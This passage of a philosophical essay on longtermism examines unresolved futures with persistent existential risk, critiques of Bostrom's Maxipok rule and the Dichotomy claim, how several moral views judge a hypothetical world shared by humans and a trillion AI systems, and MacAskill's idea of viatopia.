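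A society could also miss its chances one at a time until none were left. Definitions based on events fit this case badly. Greaves points out that people might naturally call the first lasting settlement in space an event, but would hardly use the word for humanity never getting round to settling there. Never becoming safe is likewise the absence of an event.

Ord has also considered measuring potential by how well the future would go if humanity followed the best possible course. By that measure, the standoff between three powers would leave humanity's potential almost untouched, because the three governments could end it if they acted wisely. Greaves objects that many catastrophes are catastrophes because people will predictably not act well. This seems true of the standoff too, since the possibility of peace does little for the people living under the three powers if those powers will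 almost certainly never make it.

An unresolved future is not automatically an existential catastrophe, but it becomes one if the chance of leaving it safely falls to a small fraction of what it was.

### Maxipok and the value of survival

The label matters in practice because of Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule ignores differences among OK outcomes, which makes sense only if those differences are small. It therefore depends on Dichotomy, the claim that nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. If Dichotomy is true, people can do little for the long-run future except make the worthless futures less likely.

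MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue against both the rule and the claim. They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if people do nothing special, and K the expected value of the future if they avoid it. An action changes these to P′ and K′, and its total effect is

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if catastrophe is avoided.

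In the main example against Maxipok, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. If the future is worth 100 without the government or a catastrophe, and 0 after extinction, removing the risk adds 1 to its expected value (the existential impact), and making civilisation less valuable subtracts 5 (the trajectory impact). The government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95, yet people following Maxipok would create it, because Maxipok tells them to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

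The verdict changes if the danger never ends. With a 5% risk in every century, the future has an expected value of 19v, where v is the value of one century. A government that cut the risk to 0.01% but made each century 5% less valuable would raise this to about 9,500v. A strong world government therefore looks most attractive in an unresolved future. Its supporters could also most easily excuse a loss of freedom there, even if it turned out to lower each century's value by much more than 5%.

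Maxipok is also a poor guide for choosing between unresolved futures. If catastrophe is eventually certain in two of them, the probability of an OK outcome is zero in both, even if one is likely to last 200 years and the other 200 million. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes extinction only if it is premature, so he could reply that extinction after 200 million years is not. But the rule would then need a date after which extinction no longer counts as premature.

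Unresolved futures also pose some difficulty for Dichotomy. At a risk of 5% a century, humanity has about an even chance of surviving 13 or 14 centuries and a 10% chance of surviving 45, so the value of such a future could vary widely. If the best future would last a million centuries, that whole range is close to worthless by comparison, and Dichotomy is unaffected. But if the best future is worth only as much as a hundred good centuries, many unresolved futures have intermediate value.

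### Three defences of Dichotomy

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. They also consider the argument that even a weak wish to do good might direct most resources in a very rich future, because people soon run out of ways to spend a fortune on themselves. But some selfish desires, such as the desire to collect galaxies, have no limit, and people who sincerely spend their wealth on morality may be wrong about what is good and build endless temples. In an unresolved future, several rival groups would have to reach the same good values before a catastrophe.

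Dichotomy could also be true if there were an upper limit to how good the future can be, and most surviving civilisations came close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, with almost no war or suffering. Few people would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which supports the idea of a limit. But for Dichotomy to hold, the limit must be low enough for most futures to approach it and high enough that humanity hasn't nearly reached it already. And if the limit applies to the whole universe, which already contains many alien civilisations, then anything humans add is a tiny part of the total, and people should act almost as if there were no limit.

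Suffering is a bigger problem for this defence, because badness seems to have no limit like the one proposed for goodness. A solar system full of tortured beings would become many times worse if it held ten times as many. Futures could therefore range from nearly worthless to extremely bad, and there is no reason to expect them to cluster. Humanity might be able to reach about 10²² star systems. If the common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible, human survival is bad on average when the chance that someone will use all those systems to produce suffering is more than one in 10²². Someone who accepted this would have reason to favour extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends.

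The remaining defence is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than nearly any other likely use, so a civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations usually grow much more slowly than the stimuli that cause them. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

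Even if this last claim is true, different groups could divide the available resources. If one group found the best use and controlled 30% of space, the future would have roughly 30% of its possible value. This argument works best with a few large groups. With millions of small ones, the average might be much the same whatever anyone did, and avoiding catastrophe would again be the main thing people could affect.

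MacAskill and Assadi add that people should be unsure about all of this, and that averaging a two-cluster picture of the future with smoother ones does not give two clusters. They accept that the average could still have two clusters if the best futures were far better in the two-cluster picture than in the smoother ones. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to wilder theories with still higher stakes, which they see as a reason to distrust it.

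Someone could defend a rule like Maxipok without Dichotomy by claiming that only extinction has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They also point out that the claim about extinction supports a different rule, which is to maximise the survival of any civilisation that humans started. That rule would give no priority to preventing an AI takeover, because the AI systems would carry on a civilisation of human origin.

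### A weaker Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi may be attacking a stronger view than most supporters of Maxipok hold. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, and that people should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. He also proposes a weaker Dichotomy, in which most things people could lock in that would lead away from the best outcomes would themselves be existential catastrophes, because they would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. He allows exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that does not.

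Most of the objections do not refute the weaker claim, because it is about most futures and allows for a few intermediate ones. It also fits the unresolved future fairly well. With a permanent risk of 5% a century, a society's future is worth 19v, about 0.2% of the 9,999v it would be worth at a risk of 0.01%. People following Maxipok would try hard to escape this future, and on these assumptions they would be right to do so.

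MacAskill and Assadi are more convincing about how to escape persistent risk. A world parliament and a single company might both be able to keep humanity safe, so Maxipok gives no reason to prefer one to the other. But the quality of life under them could differ enormously for as long as civilisation lasted.

### One world under several moral views

In one hypothetical future, ten billion people share the Earth with a trillion AI systems. Nearly everyone is healthy and rich. A human parliament and a council of AI systems must both approve any new weapon or more capable AI design. Each century brings a 5% risk of a disaster that would destroy both populations, and nobody expects the risk to change.

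On a total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, this world is good because its value, 19v, is well above zero. It is also a tragic waste, since the same society could have been about 500 times as valuable if it had become safe. Supporters of this view would accept great sacrifices to lower the risk.

This world can look much better on a bounded view, which sets an upper limit on total value. Suppose n centuries of it have a value of 1 − e^(−n/k), where 1 is the limit and k measures how slowly the total approaches it. If k is 10, the expected value of this world is 0.64, compared with 0.999 for a safe version with a 0.01% risk per century. If k is 1,000, the figures are 0.02 and 0.91. Two people who both believe in a limit could therefore disagree sharply about this world because they disagree about how slowly value approaches that limit.

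Other views count only the people who exist anyway, not those who might never be born. Someone with fifty years left to live has about a 2.5% chance of dying in the disaster, which shortens their expected life by about eight months. That is a serious danger, but most people would not give up much freedom to remove it. If medicine let people live for a thousand years, each would have a 40% chance of dying this way, and the case for safety would be far stronger even without concern for future generations.

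Suffering-focused views can reverse the verdict. If each century contains twenty units of happiness for every unit of suffering, but suffering counts thirty times as much, then every century is bad overall, and making the world safe would prolong a bad future. The kind of disaster then matters more than its probability. Painless extinction would end the suffering, while a war that left the winner running vast numbers of miserable digital minds would be worse than anything in the world described. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats suffering catastrophes as a separate category.

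Some people care less about the amount of well-being than about who makes the decisions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that people who are uncertain about morality should study the future with a wider range of approaches and through deliberative democratic processes. They object that the most popular definitions of existential risk rest on a techno-utopian idea of what humanity is for. A society that chose a modest life on Earth would not have failed just because it never settled the galaxy.

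Someone who values human self-government might prefer the shared world to safe rule by a kind AI, because people in the shared world can still say no. But if self-government is just one more good to add to each century's total, safe rule by the AI is far better. The shared world would be better only if a century of life under the AI were worth less than 0.2% as much as a century in the shared world. The preference makes sense only if self-government is more like a right, which no number of comfortable centuries could outweigh. Many people think of their own freedom this way. But the shared world gives its parliament only a veto, and it exposes later generations to a danger they never agreed to.

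The AI systems may matter in their own right. If each had 1% of the moral weight of a person, a trillion of them would count as much as all ten billion humans. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord does not mean his focus on humanity to exclude animals or humanity's successors. Greaves similarly argues that if other intelligent and sentient beings replaced humans, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. If the humans died but the AI systems flourished in three-fifths of the possible disasters, and those AI lives were as valuable as everything they replaced, the risk that mattered would be 2% a century and the future would be worth 49v. Many people would find it monstrous to leave human extinction out of the calculation in this way.

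On the same view, the shared world could be terrible if its AI systems were miserable or its council represented only a privileged few. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

### Compared with what

Much of the disagreement arises because people compare the shared world with different things. Extinction is the natural comparison for asking whether the shared world is worth having at all, and today's world is the natural comparison for asking whether it is progress. Mohseni's pre-AI baseline is a version of the second comparison. Comparing the shared world with a safe version of the same world shows how much worse the danger makes it.

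| Moral view | Compared with extinction | Compared with today's world | Compared with a safe version of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Much better | Worse if today's world has even a small chance of becoming safe | About 99.8% of the value is lost |
| Bounded, with k = 10 | Much better | Better unless today's world has a good chance of becoming safe | About 36% is lost |
| Only people who exist anyway | Better, because they live | Better | Slightly worse |
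| Suffering-focused, with each century bad overall | Worse | Depends on how much suffering there is today | Better, because it ends sooner |
| Human self-government as a right | Better | Worse in one respect, since people now share power with AI | Worse for the generations that die |
| AI welfare included | Better if AI lives are good | Depends on how AI systems live | Much worse if AI lives are good |

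The two entries about today's world becoming safe don't show how much the total and bounded views differ. Suppose today's risk is one in six a century, as Ord estimates, and today's centuries are as valuable as those in the shared world. If the risk never fell, humanity's future would be worth 5v, much less than the shared world's 19v. But on the total view, a one in 700 chance of immediately becoming safe would be enough to make today's prospects better than the shared world's. On the bounded view, the chance would have to be about 48%. People could therefore see the shared world as a rescue or as the loss of humanity's best prospects, depending on how likely they think humanity is to survive.

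Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of something extremely good happening "existential hope". Greaves discusses their term for the event itself, an existential eucatastrophe, which at least doubles the expected value of the future. Entering the shared world would be an existential eucatastrophe if people had expected a future worth 5v, but an existential catastrophe if they had expected one worth 1,612v.

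The best feasible future is a much harsher standard. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill separates helping humanity survive from helping it flourish. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* explains that flourishing deserves attention if the expected value of the future is far below its maximum, which could be true if the best future is a very narrow target. Most safe futures would then miss the target too, so falling far short of this standard is a poor reason to single out unresolved futures for criticism.

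### When it is worth staying undecided

One advantage of an unresolved future over a bad settlement is that people can still change their minds. MacAskill builds a positive ideal, viatopia, around this advantage. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The paper compares this to lost hikers climbing to higher ground to see more, even though they don't yet know where to go.

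MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which means aiming at one ideal society, and with protopianism, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopias have usually looked terrible to later generations. Protopianism gives little help in choosing between faster AI that could cure diseases and slower AI that leaves time to build wisdom and security. The "long reflection", a safe period in which humanity debates how to live, is one possible viatopia.

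A viatopia would need things useful for almost any goal, such as material wealth, scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war, and very low catastrophic risk. It should also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time. The shared world might have all of this except the low risk, in which case the longer it kept its options open, the more likely it would be to suffer a catastrophe.

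Suppose humanity must make one irreversible choice, perhaps about who may own the resources of space. A good choice is worth 100 and a bad one nothing. The probability of choosing well is 60% today, 70% after a century of reflection, 75% after two centuries and 77% after three. With a 5% risk of extinction each century, waiting one century raises the expected value from 60 to 66.5. If people survive that century, waiting a second raises it from 70 to about 71.3. Waiting a third would lower it from 75 to about 73.2, so they should choose after two centuries. If the risk were 0.01% a century, they should wait all three, and go on waiting as long as reflection kept improving their chances even slightly.

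MacAskill and Assadi suggest several ways to delay choices like this, including a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that expire unless governments renew them. These measures help most when people are learning quickly and the danger is low. When the danger is high, people might need to use the delay to reduce it before trying to reach more ambitious agreements.

Keeping a choice open has no value if nobody will ever be able to make it. For example, three powers in a standoff might keep every future open in principle for two hundred years while each blocks whatever the others propose. Options can also disappear while people wait, if one group gradually makes its position permanent.

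One reader's reply in *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim* suggests that competitive markets with several superintelligences could be a viatopia if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Another reader objects that an efficient market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which could still leave billions of people poor. The first reader agrees that redistribution would be an important part of the plan. The proposal would preserve variety and avoid a single ruler, but it would need something more to prevent a war between the superintelligences or their owners.

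In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill describes viatopia as a state where existential risk is very low and many moral views can flourish. Forethought adds that nobody should be able to overturn its structures easily. Viatopia would therefore leave open what society should become but, unlike an unresolved future, largely settle whether a government, company or AI system can seize control. If people stayed in charge of the process, that would come close to secure human control, which is a decisive outcome. Three rival powers might get there without agreeing on a common way of life if they found a lasting way to stop one another, and their AI systems, from taking over.
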